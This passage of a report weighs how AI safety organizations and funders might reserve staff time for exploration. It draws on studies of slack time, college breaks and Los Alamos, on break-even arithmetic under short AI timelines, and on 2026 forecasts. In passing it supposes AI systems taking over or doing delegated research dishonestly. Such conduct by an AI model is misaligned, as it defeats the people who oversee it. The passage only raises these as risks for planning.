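| Tenure | Permanent job security | About two-thirds start a new topic | More unusual papers, fewer hits | Weak | The employer cannot easily take it back |
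| Future of Humanity Institute | Free research as the regular job | High, after the first few years | *Superintelligence* | Weak | Closed in 2024 after conflict with its faculty |
| Leave in AI safety | Three months to two years | Three individual cases | Changes of job; a watermarking method | Weak | Each person made a separate arrangement |

The best evidence is on the Hughes appointments and the effect of sabbaticals on stress, because researchers had comparison groups for both, but neither involves a company.

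The employers look more alike in the resources they actually spent on exploration. Google's side projects probably took up 2 percent of working time at most, the national laboratories charge 4.25 percent, and Bell's research department employed about 4.5 percent of the laboratory's staff, or 15 percent of its scientists and engineers. These are shares of different things (hours, money and people), but all are below the 20 percent that Google promised.

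### What happens when students get a free week

Bell Labs had money, talent and good problems as well as freedom, so its history cannot isolate the effect of freedom. Agrawal and colleagues studied college breaks because that free time did not depend on an organization's success.

They collected 165,410 American projects posted between April 2009 and April 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund new products and artistic work. They also looked up the holidays of 200 leading colleges. For each of 10,091 cities, they compared the number of projects posted in weeks when a nearby college was on break with the number in other weeks. Their method allowed for permanent differences between cities and for anything that affected the whole country in a given week, such as Christmas.

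A break added about 0.024 projects per city per week. Cities with a college on break posted 0.396 projects a week, so the increase was about 6 percent over the 0.372 they would have posted without the break. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as an increase of up to 45 percent because they compare it with the average of 0.052, which includes thousands of small places that have no leading college and rarely post anything. They estimate that breaks led to 458 extra projects a year among more than 4 million students, or about one for every 9,000 students.

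College breaks probably do lead people to post slightly more projects. The increase appeared only in places with an above-average share of students. When engineering schools were on break, people posted more technology projects but not more art projects. When art and design schools were on break, the pattern was reversed, though the evidence for that is weaker. Postings also rose when colleges closed because of snow, which students could not have planned for. If students had only shifted their launches by a week or two, postings would have dipped in the weeks just before or after a break, but they did not.

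### More good projects and more bad ones

Free time could improve projects by letting people work on them longer, or it could encourage people to pursue poor ideas. Agrawal and colleagues put both effects into a small model. A project's value is the quality of the idea, *q*, times the effort someone puts into it, *e*. The burden of that effort is *ce*²/2, where *c* is lower when people have less else to do. People do best by adding effort until the extra burden equals the extra value, at *e* = *q*/*c*. Every launch also takes some minimum effort, such as writing a campaign page.

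In the numerical example, *c* is 2 during term and 1 during a break, and the minimum effort is 3. An idea of quality 6 gets 3 units of effort during term, for a value of 18, and 6 units during a break, for a value of 36. An idea of quality 2 would be worth 6 at the minimum effort. That effort costs 9 during term and 4.5 during a break, so people launch the project only during a break. Breaks therefore lead to better versions of good ideas, but also to some weaker projects that would not be worth launching during term.

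To test this, the economists divided the projects into 15 groups by how much money they raised. During breaks, the number of projects rose in the lowest and upper groups, fell in the second-lowest and changed little in the middle. They concluded that free time increases the number of projects at both extremes, and warned companies that it encourages too many poor projects.

Their figures support the good news better than the warning. The lowest group gained 0.0091 projects per city per week, but the second-lowest lost 0.0115, so the two together shrank slightly. The seven highest groups together gained about 0.030, more than the whole net increase. On this evidence, a break mostly adds projects that raise a fair amount of money. But money raised is only a rough measure of quality, and a research idea that few people want to fund may still be good.

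Projects posted during breaks also had longer descriptions and more updates, and their creators listed a wider range of skills. Teams became more common on complex projects, but not clearly on simple ones.

### Finishing old work or starting new work

Many of the students behind the extra projects seem to have already done the creative part in evenings and at weekends, and to have needed a free week to write the budget, make the video and plan the publicity. In the earlier version of the study, which covered 97,423 projects, Agrawal and colleagues found that most of the extra launches came in the first third of a break. That was probably too soon for anyone to have thought of an invention after the break began and have a prototype and a campaign ready. Projects launched during breaks had also taken no less time to develop than others.

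A change in Kickstarter's rules provides similar evidence. From May 2012, people posting technology and design projects had to describe their experience and show a working prototype, and hardware projects also needed a manufacturing plan. After this, breaks increased the number of projects in those two categories more than in the others. The earlier version of the study interprets this as evidence that people use free time for paperwork. The published version interprets the new rules as a filter against weak projects, because the share of projects with goals above $30,000 also rose during breaks. Both explanations could be right, since a demanding form takes time and deters people who don't much believe in their idea.

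Agrawal and colleagues say they could not tell whether the projects posted during breaks were more exploratory than others. Some people may have taken more risks because they had little to lose if they failed, and others may have hurried to launch before classes resumed.

Unlike a researcher with protected time, a student on break also has no manager waiting for other work and keeps whatever the project earns. The college loses nothing when a student spends the week on a gadget, but an employer loses a week of assigned work, so the study cannot show whether an employer would gain more than it lost. Because research can take years to produce anything worth showing, the results apply best to work that someone can complete in a few days, such as software prototypes, tools and half-finished papers.

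### Free time that exists only on paper

Employees with 15 or 20 percent time seldom get a whole week free of other duties. The management researcher Heidi Bertels has studied what happens to that time in research and development organizations. All nine responses in her pilot survey concerned programs that let staff schedule their own hours, so she could not use them to compare kinds of program. For a later study, she interviewed managers and scientists, including some at makers of coatings, adhesives and labels. She coded each meaningful statement, grouped similar ones and built her explanation from the recurring themes. This method is good for learning how a program fails, but it cannot show what proportion of programs fail.

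Overcommitment kept people from using their free time, but they also gave up free hours they did have because an urgent request felt more important. A technology manager compared urgent projects to putting out a fire and said they produce "a lot of adrenaline", which exploratory work does not. So even if a firm reduces workloads, its staff may spend the freed time on other people's urgent requests.

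People also used their free time unevenly. Bertels found that they took it when their regular work slowed down or when they were making progress on an idea of their own. These periods may not coincide, so a chemist who has a quiet March but gets a promising idea in June will get little from an average of six free hours a week.

In *PILOT*, the plan for her research project, Bertels wrote that Intuit let employees schedule their own exploration time, while Quicken Loans and TargetProcess set aside a particular time each week and Twitter gave teams longer unbroken blocks. She noted that nobody had systematically studied the problems of each arrangement. In *How to Choose and Implement Slack Time Models*, Bertels (2022) argued that each suits a different type of creative work, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving similar teams different schedules.

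In her last study of the subject, Bertels concluded that besides willing volunteers and supportive managers, a lasting program needs mentors, a suitable way to evaluate the work, and a process with simple forms and required conversations with colleagues and managers. 3M's old rule, by contrast, let people keep their projects secret. Required conversations might have spared the young John Pierce some lonely months at Bell Labs, but they might also have ended AdSense.

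Employees may also need time to believe the offer is real. A senior vice president told Bertels that all the staff eventually felt comfortable using their free time, but that some took longer, perhaps because they were used to hearing "no". Low uptake in a program's first year may therefore reflect the firm's past more than the program.

### Which employees respond

In an MIT Sloan Management Review article on slack, Rahrovani, Pinsonneault and Austin sorted employees into four types by expertise and self-rated innovativeness. They found that different kinds of slack (time, technology or support) suited different types of employee, and that different programs led to different kinds of innovation. If they are right, giving everybody the same free afternoon will help some people much more than others.

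*Innovative IT Use and Innovating with IT* (Rahrovani and Pinsonneault, 2020), a more technical paper, gives details from what appears to be the same survey. Rahrovani and Pinsonneault studied employees whose work had recently changed because of new software or other technology. They distinguished between using the technology to do the same job better and using it to change what the job produces. For example, an accountant who automates a monthly report is doing the same job better, while one who replaces the report with a live forecast for clients is changing what the job produces. The second use is riskier because it affects other people and nobody asked for it.

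The study also measured three motives: enjoying the technology, wanting to help others, and believing that the technology would improve one's own performance. Slack, meaning spare time together with extra technical support, strengthened the link between enjoyment and the riskier kind of innovation. People who wanted to help others or do better at work were more likely to innovate in this way, but slack did not measurably strengthen either link.

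The effect was modest. On the study's standardized scale, the link between enjoyment and riskier innovation was 0.08 for someone with average slack, too weak to distinguish from zero. Each additional standard deviation of slack strengthened the link by 0.11, so it would be about 0.19 for someone one standard deviation above average and about −0.03, practically zero, for someone one standard deviation below. Curious people seem to need slack before they will try something risky, while slack does little for people who are not curious.

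This fits Bertels's finding that people should choose whether to join a program. But the employees in the survey rated their own motives, slack and innovation at the same time, and someone who enjoys experimenting may notice spare time that a bored colleague overlooks. Rahrovani and Pinsonneault also excluded programmers, and most of their respondents used office or business software. The results may therefore not apply to professional researchers, who mostly chose their jobs because they are curious.

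### Why some reserves last

A rule that promises free time may stay in place long after people stop getting that time. 3M and Google both kept their rules through years of pressure, partly because an organization gives up nothing by keeping a rule that no one uses. It is harder to explain why people in some organizations kept getting the time. Ten cases, several of them chosen because they are famous, can rule out some simple explanations but cannot show how much each remaining one matters.

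Separate funding helps most when the people who want to reclaim it don't control it. LDRD has survived decades of complaints in Congress because the laboratories collect the charge automatically and no project manager can refuse to pay. Congress can still reduce the charge, as it did for fiscal year 2000. Bell's researchers lost much of their freedom within a few years after AT&T lost its monopoly income. Area 120 had its own full-time staff, but Google dismantled most of it within months because the same executives ran both Area 120 and the rest of the company. The Future of Humanity Institute had more money than it could spend, but the faculty controlled its hiring.

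More money does not guarantee exploration either. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Natividad of firms that received windfalls from unexpectedly successful projects. The firms started more projects, but they tried unsuccessfully to repeat what had just worked.

Having long stretches of unbroken time probably affects what people attempt more than it affects whether a program survives. Snow days were enough to increase launches on Kickstarter, but the Cambridge anthropologist needed a sabbatical to learn about intellectual property. Long leave does have one practical advantage, because the employer has to arrange cover in advance. A professor away for a term has a replacement to give the lectures, whereas an engineer who takes Fridays off from assigned work usually has nobody filling in to answer questions.

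People can seldom protect uninterrupted stretches of time on their own. Perlow argued in *The time famine* (1999) that understanding how workers use their time requires looking at how their work depends on one another's. If a programmer blocks out Friday but three colleagues can't continue without her answers, either she or they will lose the day. Managers make this worse because they start most of the interactions they take part in.

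Self-selection directs the time to people who want it and makes a program cheaper, since a company can easily afford a free day that only a tenth of its staff take. But a program can last without self-selection. Sabbaticals have survived since 1880 and are open to most permanent academics who have served long enough. Relying on volunteers may even weaken a program politically, because if only a few people in a team use their free time, the rest have little reason to defend it. Self-selection also makes the results harder to interpret, since volunteers might have been unusually inventive anyway.

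In companies, a program also depends on a route for getting ideas adopted. 3M had its Genesis Grants and its internal forum. Google's side projects lost an important route when the company closed Google Labs, though pressure on teams' productivity may have hurt them just as much. LinkedIn built the route into its program. According to Agrawal and colleagues, employees presented prototypes to judges, including the founder and the chief executive, and the winners got 30 days to work on them, with up to two 30-day extensions if they showed progress. This gives executives results to judge, but it rules out any project that would need a year to produce a prototype. Academics need such a route less because they can publish a finding without asking anyone to adopt it.

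Promotion rules probably explain low uptake better than they explain why programs end. Concern about performance reviews seems to have discouraged side projects at Google, while postdocs on LDRD projects at the national laboratories produce papers that help them get their next job. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly, and much of the Google evidence is anonymous comments. A company could test it by changing how it reviews some teams while keeping everyone's exploration time the same.

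The sharpest declines followed changes made above the researchers' level: the breakup of the Bell System, Google's job cuts, and the Oxford faculty's decision not to renew contracts. None of these decisions appears to have followed a careful count of what the free time had produced. Good results may therefore protect a program less than its supporters hope, though a program with no record of its results is even harder to defend to a new executive.

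## How a deadline changes the value of exploration

The Post-it note took 3M twelve years, and AT&T could pay for research that it might not use for decades. Many people in AI safety doubt that they have that long. They care about the horizon, the working time left in which anyone can still use a finding. When the horizon is short, a researcher who spends a month exploring has less time to make up for that month. Whether it is too short for exploration to be worthwhile depends on a few quantities that simple arithmetic can relate.

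### A break-even rule

Suppose a researcher has *H* months left and normally produces one unit of useful work a month. If she never explores, she produces *H* units. If she first explores for *c* months, she has *H* − *c* months left. With probability *p* she finds something, such as a better method, that raises her later output by a fraction *g*. Otherwise she carries on as before. On average she then produces (*H* − *c*)(1 + *pg*) units, which is more than *H* when

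*pg* > *c*/(*H* − *c*).

If a researcher spends one month exploring, with a 10 percent chance of raising her later output by 50 percent, each remaining month yields an average of 5 percent more. She then needs 20 months to recover the month she spent exploring, so she breaks even if she has 21 months in total.

The break-even horizon is shorter if other people can use the finding. If it helps ten people, counting the researcher, the group gains half a month's output for every month left, and the break-even horizon falls to 3 months. Colleagues rarely adopt a new method at once, though, and each month of delay adds a month to the break-even horizon. With *n* users and a delay of *d* months, exploring pays off if *H* is greater than *c* + *d* + *c*/(*npg*). The table keeps the gain at 50 percent and varies the other values.

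| Time spent exploring | Chance of success | People who benefit | Delay before use | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 1 | None | 21 months |
| 1 month | 10% | 10 | None | 3 months |
| 1 month | 10% | 10 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 2% | 1 | None | 101 months |
| 1 month | 2% | 10 | 6 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 10% | 1 | None | 63 months |
| 3 months | 30% | 1 | None | 23 months |

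All of these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *g* at 3M, Google or any of the other organizations. A researcher can hardly tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent one, yet the difference moves her break-even horizon from under two years to more than eight. The number of users matters just as much, and an organization can influence it more easily, for example through internal seminars like 3M's.

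### When nobody knows the deadline

Now suppose the horizon is equally likely to be 6 months or 60. In the short case, the lone researcher loses 0.75 of a month's output by exploring, because she regains only 0.25 in the remaining five months. In the long case, she regains 2.95 over 59 months, for a net gain of 1.95. The average is a gain of 0.6, so she should explore, although it would be a mistake if she knew she had only 6 months. The calculation depends only on the average horizon, which is 33 months here. Exploring would lower her expected output only if she thought the short case was more than 72 percent likely.

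This compares exploring now with never exploring, but she could also wait. If she does her assigned work for six months and the deadline has not arrived, she can explore then, with 54 months left, and gain 1.65. The chance of that is one half, so the expected gain from waiting is about 0.8, compared with 0.6 from exploring now. Waiting is better here because she will know at six months whether the deadline has arrived. If the deadline had the same small chance of arriving every month, she would learn nothing by waiting and should start at once. A team of ten should start at once in either case, since exploring is worthwhile for them even with 6 months left.

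Findings also go out of date. If the new method stays useful for only two years, the gain in the long case shrinks to 0.2, and exploring now loses about 0.3 on average. A month of assigned work may be worth more in the short case, when fewer people have had time to work on the problem. If it is worth 2.6 times as much, the possible loss cancels the possible gain. Changes like these can therefore easily reverse the result for a lone researcher, but exploring something that a whole team could use remains worthwhile under most of them.

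The rule leaves out a good deal:

- Rest, new skills and a better choice of job, which was the main benefit of Ajeya Cotra's leave.
- The option to stop early. A researcher who sees after a week that an idea is hopeless loses a week, not a month.
- Fixed dates. If a safety test has to be ready before a company releases a model, losing a month may make the test useless.
- Harm from wrong findings that colleagues adopt.
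- The chance that the current work is worthless, in which case a new direction is worth far more than a 50 percent improvement.

### How long forecasters expected to have in 2026

Forecasts of AI progress changed quickly during 2026. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considered when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter.

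Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

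Others disagree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at not far below 50 percent. In her interview with Wiblin, recorded in 2025, Cotra expected AI that beats every human expert at remote computer work to arrive in the early 2030s. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, gave a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years.

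These milestones differ, and none of them is the horizon. Human safety research could stop mattering earlier, if companies have already settled on their methods, or keep mattering long afterwards, if governments slow development. But if useful work did end in December 2027, a researcher who started exploring in December 2026 would have 12 months. With the illustrative inputs, that is too short for exploration to be worthwhile for someone working alone, but long enough if it produces a finding that ten people can use, even if they take six months to adopt it.

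Ord argues for planning with the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. A new book therefore keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who puts the chance at 80 percent should count only 20 percent of that value, so for that person the book must be five times as good as a quick alternative to be worth writing. Ord wrote before the November forecasts and his figures may have changed since, but the method doesn't depend on them.

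Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A single researcher can seldom avoid both problems, but an organization can by giving some people quick work and others slow work.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

Ord had considered the same problem in a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, written at the Future of Humanity Institute. Experts then typically expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. Ord gave one reason to postpone work on a distant risk and several to start soon.

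The reason to postpone is what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work loses value if people postpone it. Changing direction, training, and recruiting people who will recruit others all help more the sooner they happen. Ord also mentioned "serial depth", meaning that some research has stages that must happen one after another, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this effect, because the examples he knew from business covered only a couple of years. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave an example of an idea that takes long thought: sawing weapons in half with a huge circular saw,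 so that the other side's spy planes could see that they were gone.

Exploration mostly serves to change direction, which Ord called course setting. In 2014 he argued that it should come first and fill much of the early years. A short deadline weakens the case for this in two ways. Researchers can now study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones they expect, so they are less likely to waste effort on the wrong technology. They also have fewer years in which to benefit from a better direction. A week of exploration that could redirect a team is still justified, but a slow search for a new field is much harder to justify than it was in 2014.

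### The case for working only on what is urgent

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave Ord a reason to do some direct work early even when the risk looks distant. Nobody knows when the danger will come, the number of people working on it is growing, and each additional person helps less than the one before. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so an extra month of direct work may be worth more than it would be if the danger came later.

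Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought accepts that the 2027 scenario is the most neglected and probably the most dangerous. In the later scenarios, though, people have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem, and the world may handle the arrival of advanced AI better. For efforts to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought concludes that people who can do useful direct work immediately should probably concentrate on the 2027 scenario, whereas money achieves more in the 2035 scenario. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and has limited confidence in its methods.

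If that is right, researchers and funders should use different horizons. An experienced researcher who can test a system that companies will release next spring has a strong reason to do it now. A funder can't usefully spend all its money by then, and loses less by paying for slower work. Urgent work is also less risky than it seems because, according to Forethought, people who prepare for the early scenario build a research community that can turn to other problems if there is more time.

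Putting everyone on urgent work still has two weaknesses. The twentieth person on a safety test adds less than the second, so a team loses little by letting the twentieth explore. The list of urgent tasks may also be wrong, and a team that works only on that list has nobody free to find out.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) disputes an assumption shared by both sides of this argument, that people must finish the research themselves. If AI systems will soon do research, they can continue work that humans left incomplete, and humans can direct them better if someone has already clarified the problem. Without such partial work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov had in mind agent foundations and decision theory, mathematical theories of how an ideal agent reasons and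 chooses, which would take humans decades to turn into practical safety methods.

In the rule's terms, the finding gets a huge number of new users just as the human horizon ends. But the gain depends on several things going right. Suppose there is one chance in two that somebody assigns the work to AI researchers, one in two that the AI researchers do it honestly and well, and one in five that the human notes improve on what they would have worked out alone. The expected gain then falls to a twentieth of the original, and the AI researchers would have to do 400 researcher-months of work to make up for one month of human exploration. A large population of AI systems might do that quickly, but when research labor is so plentiful, an extra month of it may be worth much less than a human month is today.

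Readers of Nesov's post mostly argued about whether anyone would assign the work. One thought AI companies would ignore research their leaders didn't respect, so its supporters should focus on making it credible. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models, because no company stays far ahead for long. A third expected the companies to keep their best systems to themselves once those systems became valuable or dangerous enough.

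Later events somewhat support the third reader's view. On November 30, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a letter to the prime minister. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An outside theorist may therefore have to persuade a company after all.

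Other readers objected that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI systems that inherit it, and that people who already work on long-term theory have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument. One guessed that short timelines cut the value of such research by a factor of ten. The argument is still a good reason to write down open questions clearly, along with ways to check the answers, since even someone who uses AI research but distrusts it could benefit from that. It is a weaker reason to spend a year on a theory that nobody can test.

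### Do cheaper experiments help?

AI already does a lot of research work, but the evidence on how much it helps comes largely from the companies that sell it. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration but called this very uncertain.

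Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He also writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

According to Inc. Russia's account of the British letter, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI agents can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He says the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 percent reliability lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Both accounts could be right if researchers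 give their agents many small tasks and still connect the results themselves.

Faster research makes exploration more attractive if the deadline stays fixed. If agents let the lone researcher test an idea in a week, her break-even horizon falls from 21 months to about 5. Her assigned work also gets faster, but this increases the loss from a missed week and the gain from a discovery in the same proportion. Faster research could also bring the deadline closer. If everything goes four times as fast and the time left shrinks to a quarter, exploration is only as attractive as it was before the speedup.

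Human exploration is worth less if AI would have made the same discoveries anyway. If AI agents would soon have made four out of five of a researcher's discoveries, her real chance of contributing something new falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. The break-even horizon then rises to about 25 months, even if each experiment takes only a week.

Which effect is larger depends on what AI still does badly. The British institute writes in its letter that progress could slow because computing power and new data are scarce and because AI systems can't interpret ambiguous results on their own. Exploration produces many ambiguous results, so people should still be useful there. But the same people are also needed to check experiments, and the institute warns that AI may run more of them than humans can check. Cotra told Wiblin that checking everything would slow the work down, but that stopping could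 give AI systems the power to take over.

On this evidence, experiments that take little time and effort probably raise the value of short explorations in which a person chooses the question and interprets the result, while agents do most of the work. They lower the value of spending months building something by hand that agents could build in days a year later. A commenter on Nesov's post had already suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes much less effort. Nobody appears to have tested either idea by giving some researchers time to explore with agents and comparing them with colleagues who had no such time.

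### Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos had to design an atomic bomb as quickly as possible because the American government feared that Germany would build one first. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the laboratory divided its effort. Most of the staff worked on the "gun" design, which they thought was reliable and expected to work with both uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not want to depend on one design, so Oppenheimer assigned a small group to an alternative called implosion. He assigned an even smaller group to a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

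Implosion had little support at first. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Deke Parsons, who oversaw this work, gave it a low priority, and Seth Neddermeyer carried out the early tests in "relative obscurity". Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested improvements that excited Oppenheimer, who put Parsons's deputy, George Kistiakowsky, in charge of developing the method.

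In the spring of 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor cast doubt on the gun design. By July it was clear that the design would never work with plutonium, and Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun on July 17. Within two weeks, Oppenheimer had reorganized the staff around implosion, which still seemed unlikely to work. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945.

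The break-even rule leaves out most of the value of Neddermeyer's work, which did not make anyone more productive in 1943 but became valuable, like insurance, because the preferred plan failed. Suppose a laboratory puts 5 percent of its staff on a backup, the main plan has a 30 percent chance of failing, and the backup would then have a 30 percent chance of working. The laboratory gives up about 5 percent of its progress on the main plan for a 9 percent chance of rescuing the project. A short deadline can strengthen the case for starting a backup early, because there may be no time to start one after the main plan fails.

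The economist Richard Nelson, who also studied Bell's transistor, made a similar argument in 1959. As Lenfle explains, Nelson thought that parallel approaches suit projects in which nobody knows enough to choose confidently and there is no time to try the alternatives one by one. When a project had more time, he favored doing more background research first. Other research of that period, at the RAND Corporation, found that the benefits of adding approaches diminished rapidly beyond three or four.

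Los Alamos is therefore much stronger evidence for planned parallel approaches than for free time. Oppenheimer chose the alternative, assigned people to it and had the authority to shift the whole laboratory to it when he needed to. Neddermeyer's group worked towards the same goal as everyone else. The hydrogen bomb research was closer to a personal project. Lenfle attributes its survival partly to the physicist Edward Teller's obsession with it, and it produced no weapon for use in the war.

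Even as evidence for parallel approaches, this is a single famous success. If the gun design had worked with plutonium, people might remember the implosion group as a distraction. The group's contribution is also hard to measure. Without it, Oppenheimer could still have reorganized the laboratory in July 1944, but he would have started without a year of experiments. The project would probably have produced a bomb either way, because the uranium gun was already well advanced. Groves could also afford a strategy that few AI safety organizations can copy. Given the choice between a good method and a promising one, he preferred to build both, because time mattered more to him than money.

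Researchers at Los Alamos also knew what they were trying to build and could test whether it worked. AI safety researchers do not agree on what would make an advanced system safe, so a manager may not know which backup to assign. Free exploration could suggest candidates. Even at Los Alamos, the alternatives predated the laboratory's work plan. Physicists had discussed implosion at a seminar Oppenheimer organized in Berkeley in July 1942, months before the laboratory existed.

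## Ways for AI safety organizations and funders to reserve time

An AI safety organization that wants to reserve time for exploration has to decide how much to set aside, when people will take it and who will choose the work. The table compares four designs for a hypothetical organization with 20 researchers who each work 46 weeks a year, or 920 person-weeks in total. It assumes, for illustration, that each researcher costs $200,000 a year.

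| Design | Person-weeks | Share of the year | Longest unbroken stretch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of every week | 92 | 10% | Half a day | $400,000 |
| Two common free weeks | 40 | 4.3% | A week | $174,000 |
| Two 13-week sabbaticals | 26 | 2.8% | 13 weeks | $113,000 |
| A 6 percent reserve for staff proposals | About 55 | 6% | As long as the award lasts | $240,000 |

A reserved tenth of each week is the easiest option for staff to give up, although it looks the most generous. If only 2 of the 20 researchers use it, roughly the share who did at Google, the organization gets about 9 person-weeks of exploration, fewer than a single sabbatical would provide.

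### Half a day or a whole week

Half a day a week suits slow-moving work, such as reading outside one's field or starting an experiment that AI agents can run until the following Friday. Bertels rates loosely scheduled hours highest for incubation, which is time away from a problem that may help people see it differently. She thinks a fixed slot, such as Friday afternoon, is better for teams exploring something new, because everyone is free at once. Nobody is away for long either way, but every assigned project takes about 11 percent longer. The scheme would probably fail as Google's did, because people would skip the half day whenever a paper or a safety test was due.

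A common free week is long enough to replicate a surprising result or build a tool, and colleagues can work on it together. For a team of 20, each free week takes up 20 person-weeks. The team would have to become about 2.2 percent more productive on average to regain that time in the other 45 weeks of the year. A tool that saved everybody an hour a week from the start would be enough.

A free week mainly disrupts outsiders who need an answer that week, so one or two people should stay on call and take their free week later. The week could fail if people use it to catch up on overdue work or compete to give the best demonstration. An organization can reduce deadline pressure by asking for notes instead of demonstrations, and by holding a second free week a few months later so that people can return to an idea.

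Small teams have good reason to worry about losing time, and exploration weeks that everyone takes together disrupt them less than sabbaticals. A team of five has 230 person-weeks a year, so one 13-week sabbatical takes almost 6 percent of its time and may remove its only specialist for a quarter of the year. Two shared exploration weeks take 4.3 percent of a team's time, whatever its size, and nobody has to wait for an absent colleague. A team that can't spare two weeks could begin with two days.

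### Sabbaticals, and rest under its own name

A 13-week sabbatical gives someone a real chance to learn a new field or recover from exhaustion. But if two people go each year, a team of 20 needs ten years to give everyone a turn. A researcher who expects useful work to end in 2028 will see little value in waiting for one. The organization would have to choose people by need instead of seniority, and each choice would be awkward.

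A sabbatical disrupts one person's projects, which either stop or have to be handed to a colleague and later handed back. It would probably fail if the researcher came back to the same workload, since most of the relief felt by the academics in Davidson's study was gone within months.

A leave this long is hard to justify by its findings alone when the horizon is short. Under the break-even rule, someone working alone needs 23 months to make up for three months of exploration with a 30 percent chance of a large gain. Keeping staff is a better argument. If an organization loses 26 weeks of work while it hires and trains a replacement for each researcher who leaves, two sabbaticals a year break even by preventing one departure. If three people normally leave each year, one of them would have to stay because of the sabbaticals, which is a lot to expect. Ajeya Cotra's leave probably kept her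 at her organization for a while, but nobody knows how often that happens.

Critics may also suspect that a research sabbatical is a paid holiday. Sometimes it will be, because exhausted people will write a research plan if they need one to get time off. The organization should therefore offer separate recovery leave, fund it as a staff benefit and require no report. It can judge that leave by whether people feel better and stay. Research leave should start with a question and end with an account of what the researcher learned. Anyone who finds in the first fortnight that they mostly need sleep should be able to switch to recovery leave, so that their rest isn't recorded as failed research.

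### A reserve for staff proposals

Fifty-five person-weeks would cover nine projects of about six weeks each, or one person exploring all year with nine weeks left over. A reserve suits questions that need both time and computing. Each award disrupts the winner's team, so it should also pay for someone to cover the winner's work or release the team from part of its plan.

Applications use up some of the time the reserve is meant to provide. If all 20 researchers spend two days on a proposal, they use eight person-weeks, about a seventh of the total. A half-page proposal should be enough among colleagues who know each other's work. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, a program for individuals, limits proposals to 250 words even though most applicants are strangers.

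A reserve would also most likely fail during selection, because a panel may prefer safe proposals or the director's favorites. Drawing lots among all acceptable proposals would prevent this and leave a comparison group of people who had equally acceptable ideas but received no award.

Winners may then refuse to drop a bad idea. Bertels's *Organizing Time for Innovation* cites research on pet projects that organizations struggle to abandon. A checkpoint after two weeks would help if researchers could stop there and return the remaining time without embarrassment.

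An organization can also combine the designs, as Google did when it moved some side projects into Area 120. One shared free week and a 3 percent reserve would take about 48 person-weeks, or 5 percent of the year. People could test many ideas in the free week, drop most of them, and apply for more time on the few promising ones. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in a safety organization. It is still probably the best place to start for one that expects a short horizon, because most bad ideas would use up only a week.

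### Rules that keep the time free

Managers have to take work out of the plan before the year begins. With two free weeks, each of the 20 researchers has 44 weeks for assigned work, so the plan has to fit into 880 person-weeks instead of 920. Managers should name the papers or tests the organization will not do. If they can't name any, researchers will have free time in the policy but not in practice, as happened to many of the people Bertels interviewed.

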